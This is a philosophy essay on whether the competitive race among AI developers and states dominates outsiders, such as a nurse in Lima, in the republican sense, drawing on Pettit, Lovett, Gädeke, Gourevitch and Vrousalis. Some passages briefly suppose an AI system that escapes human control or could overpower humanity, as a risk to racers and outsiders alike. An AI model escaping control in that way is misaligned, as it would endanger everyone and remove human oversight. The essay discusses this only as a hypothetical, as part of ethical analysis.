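# Structural domination without a single dominator in competitive AI development

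## The question: can a race that nobody controls dominate people outside it?

In political philosophy, domination means living under a power that one does not control. The word comes from ancient Rome, where the *dominus* was the master of a slave. Writers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) took the slave's condition as the model of unfreedom. Modern republicans see the same condition in the subjects of tyrants and in wives under nineteenth-century marriage law. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the tradition in the 1990s, and most other writers now build on or attack Pettit's version.

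Most of these cases have an identifiable master, but the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence has no obvious one. A handful of firms, and a few states behind them, are trying to get ahead of one another. People in every country bear part of the danger, and nobody controls the race as a whole. It is not clear that such a race can dominate anyone.

### The kindly master

The standard example of domination is the slave of a kindly master. The law allows the master to whip his slaves for no reason, but he is well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. On an ordinary day his slave does what he likes, but only by the master's permission, which lasts only as long as the master's good mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds that the slave might learn how to keep on his master's good side, and so get into trouble less and less. His life would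 be improving, yet it would be odd to say that he was becoming free. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote in 1855 that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". On the republican view, the slave needs somebody to reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence on it, which improving the master's character would not do.

Domination therefore differs from interference. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, lists four ways to interfere with a person's choice: remove an option, replace it with a different one (usually by attaching a cost), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry, someone who crushes a bicycle removes the owner's option of riding it, someone who slashes a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and someone who persuades a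 credulous owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. Domination consists in being subject to a power of interference that one does not control, whether or not anybody uses it.

Interference without domination is possible too. In one of Pettit's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and orders him not to return them without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads and he refuses, Bob interferes with her. But he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and so she controls his power.

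Power is "uncontrolled" when nobody checks it, neither the people subject to it nor anyone acting on their behalf. Older texts call such power "arbitrary", which suggests whim or injustice, though it need not involve either. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) holds that a person A is free in a choice to the extent that no B has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. Republican theorists disagree about who must hold the check. Some insist that it be A, while others accept allies of A or well-designed legal limits. They agree that the check must still work if B turns hostile, so B's good character does not count as one.

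Bad luck dominates people only figuratively, because a complaint of domination is always against other people. This is true even of a hurricane that ruins more of a person's plans than many masters would. Pettit (2024) holds in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that a natural obstacle limits what someone is capable of without putting her under anyone's control. He illustrates control with a doorkeeper who stands by a set of open doors and can shut any of them at his discretion.

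### The racers and everyone else

*Racers* are the firms and states that compete to build or back the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as the United States and China. *Outsiders* are the people who are exposed to the dangers of the race but have no effective influence over any racer. A nurse in Lima who owns no shares in these companies, cannot vote in the United States and has no political voice in China is an outsider, as are a great many other people.

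The old republican case closest to the nurse's is the neglected colony. An imperial power may leave a colony almost entirely alone, but it can still interfere whenever it chooses. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that if England had the power to make the American colonists pay one penny, it had the power to take their last. Similarly, the racers may dominate the nurse even though none of them has yet done anything to her. The comparison is imperfect because the colonists knew which government had the power, while the nurse faces several racers, none of which governs her or sets the pace alone.

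Much of what drives the racers looks like a social structure. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) uses this term for norms and practices that form a pattern and shape people's dealings with one another to fit it. Some of these have the force of law, as slavery did. Others are informal, perhaps including the expectation that a firm will answer a rival's new model with a better one.

Outsiders depend on what the racers do and have no check on it, which sounds like domination. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies describe each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If a racer really cannot slow down, outsiders who hope it does are not depending on its will, which makes it harder to say that the racer dominates them.

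*Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on domination at work, describes a kidnapper who forces a man at gunpoint to act as a prisoner's jailer. The jailer does not dominate the prisoner, since he has no real choice and both of them are subject to the kidnapper. In a variant without the kidnapper, several jailers hold guns on one another, and each keeps the cell locked for fear of the rest. The prisoner is still confined, but no single person's decision keeps him there. The race resembles this variant if the employees are right about the pressure and if that pressure is as strong as a gun, which is far from certain.

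If no will decides the race's outcome, is anyone subject to a will? The race seems to belong in a different class from a hurricane, because it consists of things people do, and people made the rules and expectations behind it. Answering no would put the two in the same class.

Answering yes too readily risks counting everyone as dominated. The political scientist Keith Dowding pointed out in 2011 that, for any person, some coalition of others could always stop her from doing what she wants. If that were enough for domination, nobody could escape it and complaining about it would be pointless. Philosophers now call this the problem of "cheap domination". Part of Pettit's reply is that an agent who has power over you dominates you, but one who might only come to have it does not. This distinction is particularly relevant to AI because some of what outsiders fear is a power that no racer holds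 yet.

### Four answers

Philosophers have developed at least four ways of answering this question. They had slavery, marriage, wage labour and the clothing trade in mind, so the claims about AI below are inferences from their views.

Lovett and Pettit hold that only agents, whether individuals or suitably organised groups, can dominate. Structures give agents their power, but can themselves be called dominating only "in a derived sense". On this view, which this report calls agent-centred republicanism, the race itself dominates nobody, but the nurse is dominated if some particular firm, state or organised group has an uncontrolled power to interfere with her.

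Others think that many participants sustain domination together. Alex Gourevitch argues that a Roman slave had many masters, because the citizens who defended the legal system and caught runaways helped his owner keep him enslaved. Gädeke uses the word "dominator" more narrowly and calls those who merely help to sustain the relation peripheral agents. But she also thinks that shared norms and practices can disempower a person when no particular dominator is present, which she calls systemic domination. Outsiders might then be dominated through what the racers and their supporters do together, even if no single racer has decisive power.

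A bolder answer is that institutions or competition can themselves dominate. *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (Hasan 2021) argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. William Clare Roberts finds a related idea about market forces in Marx, and *Slavery with extra steps* (2024) tries to extend Pettit's concept of domination to markets. If any of these arguments applies to AI, the competition could dominate outsiders no matter how little choice each racer has.

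One can also condemn the race while denying that it dominates anyone. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes structural injustice, in which many people acting mostly within accepted rules leave others unjustly vulnerable. Her factory owners, like the racers, say that competition leaves them little choice. Her definition mentions a "threat of domination", so her account doesn't fit this answer exactly. But people can be under threat of domination without being dominated, and outsiders could have the kind of complaint she describes even if the race doesn't dominate them.

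### What hangs on the answer

All four camps could agree that the nurse in Lima is badly placed, but whom she may call to account depends on whether she is dominated, and by whom. Accountability is a duty to give reasons for one's conduct to particular others who can judge it and impose a consequence. If one firm dominates her, she knows whom to complain to. If many people sustain the domination, she may also have a claim on investors and suppliers, though it is less clear what each of them would have to answer for. Competition cannot give reasons, so those who think it dominates by itself still have to say which people would answer for it. Young would ask everyone who contributes to an injustice to help change it, without blaming most of them.

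The answer also affects what remedy outsiders need. Suppose a racer takes great care over safety, but only because its managers are decent people. That care may be enough if the outsiders' only problem is that they are in danger. But if the racer dominates them, its managers are in the position of the kindly master, and the outsiders' safety, too, depends on the managers' permission.

The answers differ mainly because of three disagreements. These are easy to find in Lovett and Pettit's formula, in which A is free so long as no B has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily.

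A company or a state can be B, since it is organised to form judgements and pursue purposes of its own. So can a looser team, such as the people who join a boycott. Shoppers whose separate purchases move a price are a harder case, because they don't coordinate with one another. The racers watch one another closely but have no common plan for the race as a whole. Agent-centred republicans and their structural critics disagree most about whether unorganised agents can hold power together.

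Whether someone acts "voluntarily" also depends on whether they could reasonably do otherwise. The jailer with a gun at his head could not. A firm that would lose customers by slowing down is under much less pressure, and a firm that would go bankrupt is somewhere in between. How free the racers are to slow down is largely a question of fact, and the answer may differ between companies and governments.

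The remaining disagreement concerns A. An AI system that escapes human control may harm the engineers who built it and the officials who funded it, as well as the nurse in Lima. Each racer is exposed to what the other racers do, and cannot fully control them either. Since racers and outsiders share the danger, anyone who says that the race dominates outsiders in particular has to name another difference between the two groups. The obvious candidate is the nurse's lack of influence over any racer, but a small firm that is losing the race may not have much influence over the leaders either.

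## The view that only agents can dominate

Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, so they would ask anyone who said the AI race dominated her which agent was doing it. "To be dominated is to have a master", Lovett writes, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The master can be a human being, a company or a government, but not a custom, a market or a contest.

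### Why there has to be a master

Thomas Hobbes thought that any external obstacle makes a person unfree if it stops her from doing what she wants. On his view, a landslide that closes a road takes away a traveller's freedom just as a roadblock does. Pettit holds instead that only control by another agent makes a choice "properly unfree".

The traveller can argue with the soldiers at the roadblock, bribe them, or ask a court to order them away. They can also take a dislike to her and keep her waiting, so she has a reason to stay on their good side, as does anyone who lives at the discretion of others. She would have no such reason if a landslide blocked the road, because there would be nobody to argue with or offend. She can also seek a check on the soldiers' power, a remedy that would be useless against a landslide.

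Agent-centred republicans think the idea of domination would stop being useful if it covered every constraint. Pettit considers the suggestion that impersonal forces dominate people whenever the people affected fail to control them. He replies that, by that standard, people ought to regulate every unplanned change in their language, in the manner of the Académie Française. The example is a little too easy, because language change doesn't threaten anyone's life. A critic could limit the claim to forces that people create and that put lives at risk. The critic would still have to explain why such a danger amounts to mastery when nobody has any discretion over it.

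### Power at will, and knowing about it

In his 2026 draft, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Human beings, companies and states fit this definition, and perhaps some looser groups do too. The definition doesn't require a biological body, so an AI system that pursued its own goals might also qualify. Some republicans would disagree. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no wills.

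An agent dominates someone only if it can interfere in her choices at will, or nearly so. An employer who can fire a worker for her political views dominates her less if firing her is difficult or risky. On Pettit's account, domination also varies with how heavy a penalty the agent can impose, and with whether its power is lasting or, like a burglar's, depends on a lucky opportunity. It therefore makes sense to ask both whether an AI company dominates the nurse and how much.

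Republicans are most concerned with what they call the basic liberties, the choices a person needs in order to live well in her society, such as speaking her mind, moving house or changing jobs. An AI disaster that killed the nurse would take all of these from her. Losing her job to an AI system would be different. Pettit says a new technology can unintentionally deprive people of resources by making their hard-earned skills redundant. He wants welfare laws to compensate them, partly so that nobody can exploit their plight, but he does not treat the technology's makers as their masters.

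The draft also requires the dominator to know about its own power. Pettit says that an agent unaware of its means of interfering has "a material power of interfering but not a power of interference, period". For example, a man who does not know there is a gun under his floorboards cannot threaten his neighbours with it. The person under the power does not need to know about it. If she learns only years later that someone could have ruined her, she was still unfree at the time.

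On Pettit's view, a dominator need not know its victims individually. A slave-owner does know his slaves individually, but *Up Close and Personal* points out that Pettit also counts as dominators the distant owners of a large corporation, who may know their workers only as numbers on a page. He even counts a corporation that could wreck a town's economy by leaving, though its directors could hardly say which restaurants would close. So an AI company could not excuse itself by saying that it had never heard of the nurse, because knowing that its decisions affect people like her would be enough.

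### How much protection is enough

An agent with such power dominates unless something outside it keeps the power in check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lovett denies that the powerful can reduce domination at all by regulating themselves. Pettit allows that an internal obstacle might reduce it, but only if it disables the agent as a deep neurosis would. By this standard, a safety policy that an AI company wrote for itself and can rewrite next year does not check its power. A regulator that the company cannot escape would. Public opinion sometimes would too, since Pettit accepts that social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to keep the rich from using some of their powers.

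No protection is complete, so republicans need some idea of how much is adequate. Pettit's answer is the "eyeball test". A person has enough protection if she can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere with her. Lovett and Pettit would apply the most demanding local standards of what counts as a good reason. The test doesn't depend on how she feels, so a timid woman with whom nobody can interfere passes even if she never looks up, and a slave fails even if he is defiant enough to stare his master down.

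The fear must also have the right source. Someone who wants a pay rise may defer to the person with the deciding vote, but this alone does not show that she fails the test. The test applies only once it is clear that the other party has a power to interfere. Lovett and Pettit compare it to looking at a child's spots. A parent can conclude from fading spots that the measles is over only if the child had measles to begin with.

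The test is harder to use across a border. Pettit defines a free person relative to a particular society, usually a country, and his 2024 chapter sets global questions aside. It does mention that he has argued elsewhere for an international order in which peoples are free from domination by one another and by multinational bodies. On that approach, the first question might be whether an AI company dominates the people of Peru. The nurse will probably never meet anyone who runs such a company, and deferring to them would do her no good because they would not notice. But she may have good reason to be afraid, and fear is enough to fail the test.

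### Why long odds do not make a person free

The kindly master may be very unlikely to turn cruel, so it is puzzling that his slave should count as no freer than any other slave. The philosopher Ian Carter uses probability to explain what is wrong with having a master. In a passage quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, he writes that people who live under domination are less free because they are more likely to suffer constraints than they would be otherwise. If that is the whole explanation, a slave becomes freer as his master becomes more reliably kind.

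Pettit and Lovett also care about probability, but they focus on the chance that interference would succeed if the powerful party attempted it. The overall chance that a master interferes is the chance that he turns hostile multiplied by the chance that he then succeeds. If these are 1 per cent and 90 per cent, the slave faces a 0.9 per cent risk. A kinder master, with only a 0.1 per cent chance of turning hostile, would reduce the risk to 0.09 per cent. A law that cut the original master's chance of success to 9 per cent would reduce it by the same amount. If only the overall risk counts, the two changes are equally good. For Pettit and Lovett, only the law makes the slave freer, because it makes interference unlikely to succeed however the master happens to feel.

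Niko Kolodny, a critic of republicanism, objects that the slave's complaint against a well-behaved master is about an imaginary world in which the master behaves badly. Pettit answers that the master's power is a fact about the actual world, and that the slave can object to it even when a whipping is very unlikely. But a power that someone might acquire and does not yet have gives the slave reason to worry only in proportion to the odds.

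Likewise, an AI system able to overpower humanity does not dominate the nurse as long as nobody has built it, though she can object strongly to the risk. Her better argument that she is dominated rests on what the competing developers can already do, which includes deciding whether to go on building.

### What structures contribute

Pettit and Lovett think that domination ordinarily depends on social structures. Critics often accuse them of ignoring this, and they reply that no republican is so naive. Nineteenth-century husbands, for example, owed their power to law and custom, including employers' refusal to hire women, which made women more dependent on marriage. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to maintain slavery in the South. Lovett and Pettit hold that people like these employers and Northerners can share moral responsibility for domination, but they reserve the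 word "dominator" for the husband and the slave-owner. On their view, a structure dominates only in the derived sense that it can, in Pettit's phrase, "facilitate or program for" domination by others.

People who hold this view can still oppose structures. *Up Close and Personal* argues that the reason to oppose them is the personal domination they produce, and tests the idea on communities that slashed regulations in the hope of attracting a new Amazon headquarters. No particular corporation dominated these communities at the time, but they were inviting such domination. Someone who objects only to personal domination can therefore object to the conditions that drove the communities to slash regulations.

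The same reasoning extends to the AI race, though *Up Close and Personal* is about work and does not make the connection. If a government hesitates to regulate its AI companies for fear that another country's companies will overtake them, the race leaves its own companies with more unchecked power. The nurse could complain about the race much as a Victorian wife could complain about marriage law. In each case the master would be someone the structure had made powerful.

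### When exposing someone to a risk dominates her

Masters and husbands interfere on purpose, but an AI company could also harm outsiders by accident. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) ask when exposing other people to a risk amounts to dominating them.

Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a case from Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars. In 2018 residents slashed the cars' tyres, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a man named O'Polka, whose wife complained that nobody had asked the family whether they "wanted to be part of their beta test". The boy was unhurt, so the family had suffered only what philosophers call a pure risk, one that never turns into harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the O'Polkas still had a complaint, because someone else had been deciding how safe their street would be.

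They find three features in the case that are typical of domination. The company had a *power difference* over the family, since it could endanger them without being endangered in return. The O'Polkas were in a position of *dependency*, because they could not easily avoid the effects of the company's decisions. The company's power was also *arbitrary* in Pettit's sense, because the people subject to it had no control over it. Self-driving car companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were laxer, and no law required them to consult residents.

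Maheshwari and Nyholm do not think a power difference is strictly necessary for domination. In their view, two drunk drivers who endanger each other can dominate each other even though they are equals.

It is less clear that an unintended risk is interference. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the company interfered negligently by replacing the option of a safe walk with a riskier one. Pettit gives this view some support in his 2026 draft, where he writes that replacing an option may involve raising the probability of a consequence that matters to the person choosing. He also includes the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests among the powers that can dominate.

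But elsewhere Pettit ties interference to intention. Hamilton quotes his 1996 description of interference as "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". In Hamilton's example, a Metro passenger takes a seat without knowing that it is another passenger's favourite, which spoils her plan but does her no injustice. Even in 2026, Pettit distances himself from theorists who think that people can interfere without knowing it.

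These remarks are consistent if the agent must know about the risk rather than the harm. A company that has considered the danger and goes ahead knows that it is making other people's options worse, even if it hopes nothing will go wrong. A company whose product unforeseeably hurts someone does not know this, and is more like the passenger on the Metro. Pettit does not draw this distinction explicitly, but it would let him count reckless AI development as interference without counting every accident.

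The account may also count too much as domination. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park exposes strangers to a slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that this may involve an element of domination, which the benefits of playing in parks usually outweigh. This is a large concession, since Pettit and Lovett want a concept of domination that does not apply everywhere. A better reply would use Pettit's older requirement, which Maheshwari and Nyholm adopt, that a dominator can interfere with impunity. A frisbee player who injures someone may have to answer for it in court. Pettit also thinks that people need no protection against interference that does only trivial harm.

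### One developer, and then the others

Pettit and Lovett developed their conditions with masters, husbands, employers and governments in mind, so any judgment about an AI company has to be inferred from them. A leading AI developer is clearly an agent, and it may already have some power over the nurse. Hamilton argues that companies can use social media and advertising algorithms to influence what people think and do, and that users have little power over them in return. Google and Meta both run such platforms. If the nurse uses them, either company can misrepresent her options from California. But they would have this power even without a race to develop AI.

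The race also exposes the nurse to another power, the power to decide to train or release a dangerous system. Here the features that Maheshwari and Nyholm describe fit her better than they fit the O'Polkas. The O'Polkas lived under the government that had let the cars in, and could at least have tried to change its policy. As a last resort, they could have moved to another town. The nurse has no vote in the developer's country, and if the danger is worldwide she has nowhere to move to.

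Gädeke poses a dilemma for Pettit about an armed mugger, who must dominate either everyone he could shoot, which seems too many people, or only the person he points his gun at. An AI developer may be able to endanger everyone in the world without targeting anyone. Since Pettit makes domination depend on having power and not on using it, he seems committed to saying that the developer dominates everyone it knows it can seriously endanger.

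A company whose own employees have signed a public letter about the race can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger in general terms. But it may not know everything its systems can do. If a system has a dangerous ability that nobody has discovered, then on Pettit's definition the company cannot yet use that ability to dominate anyone. The company could therefore limit its power over outsiders by testing its systems less, which is a strange implication for a theory of freedom. Pettit could answer that a company that chooses not to look for such abilities is knowingly running a risk, but this answer works only if he counts running the risk as interference.

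The laws of the company's own country might control it on the nurse's behalf, since some republicans accept a check that other people exercise in common cause with the person it protects. If an American regulator blocked a dangerous system for the sake of Americans, it would protect Peruvians as well. This would be a real check, because it would hold even if the company turned reckless. But the nurse would then depend on the American government instead of the company, because that government would have to keep the regulator in place and she has no say over it either. Her own government may not be able to do much about the company, since Hamilton finds that single states struggle to hold multinational technology companies to account.

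On the agent-centred view, a leading developer dominates the nurse if its own decisions can put her in serious danger, it knows this, it has a real choice, and nobody can stop it on her behalf. Competition may limit its choice, and experts disagree about the danger, but it seems much less doubtful that nobody can stop the developer on her behalf.

A developer far behind the leaders may fail the test for a dominator simply because it can do little harm, even if it is more reckless than they are. *Up Close and Personal* compares a married man who campaigns against Victorian marriage law with a bachelor who defends it. Only the husband dominates a wife, but the bachelor deserves more blame. Likewise, a careful company with the world's most powerful system may dominate the nurse while a careless company far behind it does not.

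The United States and China are agents too, and each could endanger a person in ways unrelated to AI. Within the AI race, a state that orders or funds a dangerous project helps to impose the risk on her, and it may itself dominate her if the project depends on its decision. A state that merely allows a company to go ahead looks more like the people who enforced the laws of slavery. It shares responsibility for her situation, but the company is in the master's position.

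### Many dominators, but no dominating race

An agent-centred republican could thus count several dominators, perhaps a number of companies and a government or two. Each has its own power over the nurse and would keep it if the others disappeared. The race would not count as a dominator because it has no will for her to depend on, though it helps to explain why the companies have so much power and so few checks.

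This leaves a gap where the racing companies create the danger together. Suppose that ten companies each add a risk too slight to count as interference, as the frisbee player does, and that the ten risks add up to a serious one. As long as the companies act separately, no one dominates the nurse through these risks. If they merged and the new company ran the same total risk, it would dominate her, though she would be in no more danger than before. Pettit and Lovett can accept this result, because they never meant domination to measure danger. Yet it is odd that she could complain of domination only after the merger, when she had no more say over the ten companies than she has over the one. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that their account should also apply to risks that arise from the "disparate actions of many individuals", but for simplicity they focus on cases where particular agents impose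 the risk.

Pettit's draft does allow that someone can suffer an injustice that no one in particular has done to her. She can take her complaint to the state, a bystander that can put things right by changing the laws that left her exposed. For a worker whose employer has too much power, that state is usually her own. But the nurse's government has little means of slowing the AI race, and the governments best placed to slow it are taking part in it.

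## The view that many participants together sustain domination

An AI developer depends on investors to pay for its computers, other companies to make its chips, customers to buy its products and governments to protect it. An agent-centred republican can blame all of them for helping the developer dominate the nurse in Lima, but still thinks that the domination involves only two parties, the developer and the nurse. Some structural accounts count the helpers as parties too.

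### The mugger in the park

Gädeke starts with the example of a mugger who points a gun at a woman walking through a park and demands her valuables. He could still shoot her if she hands them over, so she seems to be at his mercy. Pettit, who thinks that any degree of domination makes a person less free, counts the mugger as a dominator. Gädeke asks whom else in the park the mugger dominates.

On Pettit's view, people can dominate others without using their power over them. The mugger must then also dominate a man sunbathing on the grass who has not noticed him, which seems to stretch the word "dominate" too far. Pettit could reply that the mugger dominates only the woman. But the difference between her and the sunbather is that the mugger is interfering with her, so this reply makes domination depend on interference after all.

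Pettit's other conditions rule out a mugger who left his gun at home, and people at the far end of the park whom the mugger hasn't seen, but they do not distinguish the woman from a sunbather in plain view. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman avoids this problem by requiring actual or attempted interference, but on her account a kindly master who never interferes does not dominate. Gädeke wants to count him as dominating, so she limits the kinds of power that count as domination.

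Gädeke counts power as domination only if it is robust. In a society where the sexes are equal, a man may be able to assault a woman if he finds her alone, but a passer-by would stop him and a court would punish him. His power is merely opportunistic, because it disappears when the circumstances change. Gädeke contrasts him with a man in a society where people treat a woman's "no" as a move in a game of flirtation and courts hardly ever convict. This man will get away with an assault no matter who is watching or how well the woman can defend herself. Gädeke calls his power structurally constituted because it comes from shared norms and practices. Similarly, a master has power over a slave who may be stronger and cleverer than he is, because the law supports only the master.

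Whether the mugger dominates anyone therefore depends on the society around the park. If people tolerate the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed but none of the men, although he could shoot people in both groups. If the police would pursue him no matter whom he robbed, he does not dominate anyone, even the woman he is holding at gunpoint.

That last verdict is hard to accept. Gädeke agrees that the mugger threatens the woman and takes away choices, but she thinks a society that punishes him upholds the woman's standing as an equal. Her view also handles one objection better than Pettit's does. Kolodny objects that republicans would have to protect everyone against anything that anyone else might do. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi replies that this objection loses much of its force against Gädeke, because on her account the mere possibility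 of interference is not enough for domination.

### Peripheral agents and systemic domination

Robust power depends on what other people do. The man in the sexist society relies on everyone who repeats that women bring assaults on themselves, including some women. Gädeke calls these people peripheral agents, a term she takes from Thomas Wartenberg. They aren't dominators, because none of them has a robust power to interfere with the particular woman.

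Peripheral agents can also disempower someone who has no dominator. Gädeke describes a woman who avoids men altogether, working at a helpdesk for women and living in a women's housing project. No man has power over her that he could use now, but she still sees advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars, and men still comment on her looks in the street. Pettit would say she is only at risk of domination, but Gädeke thinks she already suffers systemic domination, because she has no say over norms that define her as inferior. She depends on "the impersonal, accumulated will" of everyone who upholds them.

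Domination may express an impersonal will, but Gädeke denies that the system has any power "over and beyond the agents acting within it". The norms last only as long as people act on them. Icardi likewise insists that people under systemic domination are still dominated by someone. An unemployed person has no employer to obey, but she is in a weaker position than employers, and people made the arrangements that put her there.

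It is still unclear who dominates the woman at the helpdesk if the system has no power of its own and peripheral agents aren't dominators. Gädeke answers in a footnote that peripheral agents are "agents of domination" in the sense that they take part in a relation that denies the woman's status. Many people thus share in dominating her, though none is her master. Someone who believes domination means subjection to a will can object that an accumulated will is only a metaphor, since nobody has it.

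### Many masters

Gourevitch is more willing to count people who help sustain domination as dominators themselves. *Up Close and Personal* reports his view that each Roman citizen who stood ready to defend slavery dominated every slave. He therefore has to relax Pettit's requirements about knowledge and intention, because a citizen who would help catch any runaway may never have heard of a particular slave.

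Gourevitch extends the argument to wage labour. Workers can change employers, but Gourevitch thinks they have "no reasonable alternative" to working for somebody, as Bryan (2022) explains in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*. They own no land or machinery, they may not steal, and some of them can become owners, but not all. Every owner willing to defend this distribution of property is therefore among their masters. Friedrich Engels had written that the worker was "the slave of the entire bourgeois class".

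Gourevitch (2015), in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, says that he once doubted whether republicans could make sense of the labour market, because a slave is subject to a specific master while the market is anonymous. Nineteenth-century American workers changed his mind. His book opens with the mostly black sugar workers of Louisiana, who went on strike in 1887 for higher wages and for payment in money instead of tickets that only the plantation shops accepted. The planters threatened to replace them with convicts. The state militia broke the strike and drove thousands of strikers into Thibodaux, where a judge declared martial law. White vigilantes organised by the judge then killed strikers and their families for three days.

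No planter could have kept the workers down alone, so the example fits the idea of many masters well. But the militia, the judge and the vigilantes knowingly worked together. People elsewhere who bought the sugar also helped keep the plantations in business, and they were much less obviously anyone's masters.

### Dominators, dominated and regulators

In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis distinguishes having power from giving it to someone else. In one of his examples, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price for pulling her out. He would have done the same to a man, and might have fallen in himself. Vrousalis calls this merely interpersonal domination. He then adds someone who pushes only women into pits. The man at the edge acts as before, but he now has power over the woman as a man over a woman, and the domination is structural.

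Vrousalis argues that structural domination always involves a dominator, someone dominated and a regulator that upholds the relation between them. The regulator can be a person, a state or a norm that people have absorbed. Under capitalism, in his view, capitalists dominate workers, and the state is the chief regulator because it creates and enforces the property law that capitalists' power depends on.

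Regulators do not dominate merely by regulating. Vrousalis compares them to a cathedral roof, which enables the walls to support one another but does not have the walls' power. The same person can, however, be both a regulator and a dominator. A playground bully acts as a regulator when she urges her friends to pick on weaker children, and as a dominator when she picks on them herself.

A person who helps to cause domination is a regulator only if she does something that she could in principle recognise as a move within the institution. Vrousalis imagines tripping over a wire and knocking the leader of a feminist revolution to her death, so that patriarchy survives. His clumsiness would help patriarchy but not express it, so he would not be a regulator. Vrousalis leaves open whether a regulator must also be to blame.

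The dominators don't have to act together. Vrousalis describes a prison with 990 prisoners and ten guards, some of them former prisoners who squeezed out through gaps in the cells. Everyone could be free if the prison closed, but the guards would be worse off, so each enforces discipline for his own benefit. A guard may do this even if he wrongly expects the others to neglect their duties. The guards have no shared plan, and the proportion of guards stays at about one in a hundred without anybody intending it, but they still have collective power over the prisoners. Vrousalis thinks this power would not depend on a joint plan to keep it even if guards and prisoners elected a warden to look after everyone's welfare.

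Nobody planned the AI race, just as nobody planned this prison. But Vrousalis assumes that what is good for the guards as a group is good for each guard, whereas the competitors in the AI race might all be safer if they all slowed down, even though each gains by speeding up. Their interests come closer to the guards' over who decides, since any competitor would have more freedom to act if outsiders had no veto over it. Even then, a competitor that was losing might welcome a veto over the leaders.

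### Casting the race

All three philosophers agree that a Roman slave-owner dominated his slave. They would disagree about a citizen who caught runaways. Gädeke would call him a peripheral agent, Gourevitch a master and Vrousalis a regulator. Gädeke and Vrousalis also disagree about cases in which no one else is involved. Vrousalis thinks that if Adam and Eve were alone in the world and Adam extorted things from Eve, he would dominate her. Gädeke says that such domination is imaginable, at most, on an island with two inhabitants.

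The table below infers from their views how each would cast the AI race.

| Candidate | Gädeke | Gourevitch | Vrousalis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Dominators, if their power is robust | Masters | Dominators |
| Investors and chip suppliers | Peripheral agents | Masters, if they would defend the race | Regulators |
| Customers | Peripheral agents, if they help to keep the race's norms going | Perhaps masters | Regulators, if their purchases express support for the race |
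| Governments that treat losing as unacceptable | Peripheral agents; dominators where they run a project | Masters | Regulators; dominators where they run a project |
| The belief that "we must win" | Possibly one of the disempowering norms | Not a master | Regulator |

A leading developer probably has robust power. The nurse could complain to the police in Lima or California without stopping it, because building a dangerous system may be legal. A court might punish the developer after a disaster, but that would be little use if the disaster were worldwide. If other companies overtook today's leaders, the nurse would be in the same position towards the new ones. This matters because a particular developer's lead may last only a few months, which seems to count against robustness. Vrousalis observes that Notre-Dame would similarly keep its structure even if builders replaced every wall and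 buttress.

The developer's power also has the social support that Gädeke requires, since a company needs money, chips and a government that leaves it alone. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it could dominate people without anyone's help. An AI system that had escaped human control might be that powerful, and her account does not settle whether it would dominate anyone.

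Chip suppliers are harder to classify than the table suggests. If one supplier could stop every developer by refusing to sell, it would have more influence over the danger than most developers do. But it could not create the danger without a developer to use its chips, so it has power over the nurse only through others. Gädeke would probably still call it a peripheral agent, though an unusually important one. A large investor that could close a company by withdrawing its money is in much the same position.

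The test from the tripping example helps distinguish between customers. A student who pays for a chatbot to check her grammar gives a developer money but isn't making a move in the race, whereas an official who buys the same product to keep the country ahead of its rival is.

The nurse may pay for a chatbot too, so if customers were masters, she would be one of her own masters. Gourevitch could avoid this by counting only people who are willing to defend the race, as he counts owners who are willing to defend their property. But *Up Close and Personal* points out that many people besides owners defend private property, including a think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets and even some workers. This is less of a problem for Gädeke, because she allows one person to have several roles. On her account, the nurse can help in a small way to sustain a relation in which she is dominated.

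### Causes, or a further kind of domination?

An agent-centred republican can accept nearly everything in the table and still deny that it describes a new kind of domination. *Up Close and Personal* argues that people already have reason to oppose whatever produces personal masters, so calling the supporters of slavery or wage labour masters too adds nothing but a long, unwieldy list of masters.

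The paper tests this on a dispute about basic income. Pettit has suggested that a basic income or a well-functioning labour market could free workers from domination by making it easy to leave a bad employer. Gourevitch objects that they would still have to work for some employer. But he also says threatening to resign over a small disagreement isn't credible, because leaving a job remains burdensome. If so, the employer still has personal power over the worker, and a republican can reject Pettit's proposal without appealing to structural domination.

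A good way to test whether domination involves more than a personal master is to remove the master. Frank Lovett imagines an island where slavery is legal. One night, all the owners decide that slavery is wrong and leave forever. The law remains in force, but Lovett thinks it makes no sense to say that anyone still dominates the slaves, because nobody is left to interfere with them.

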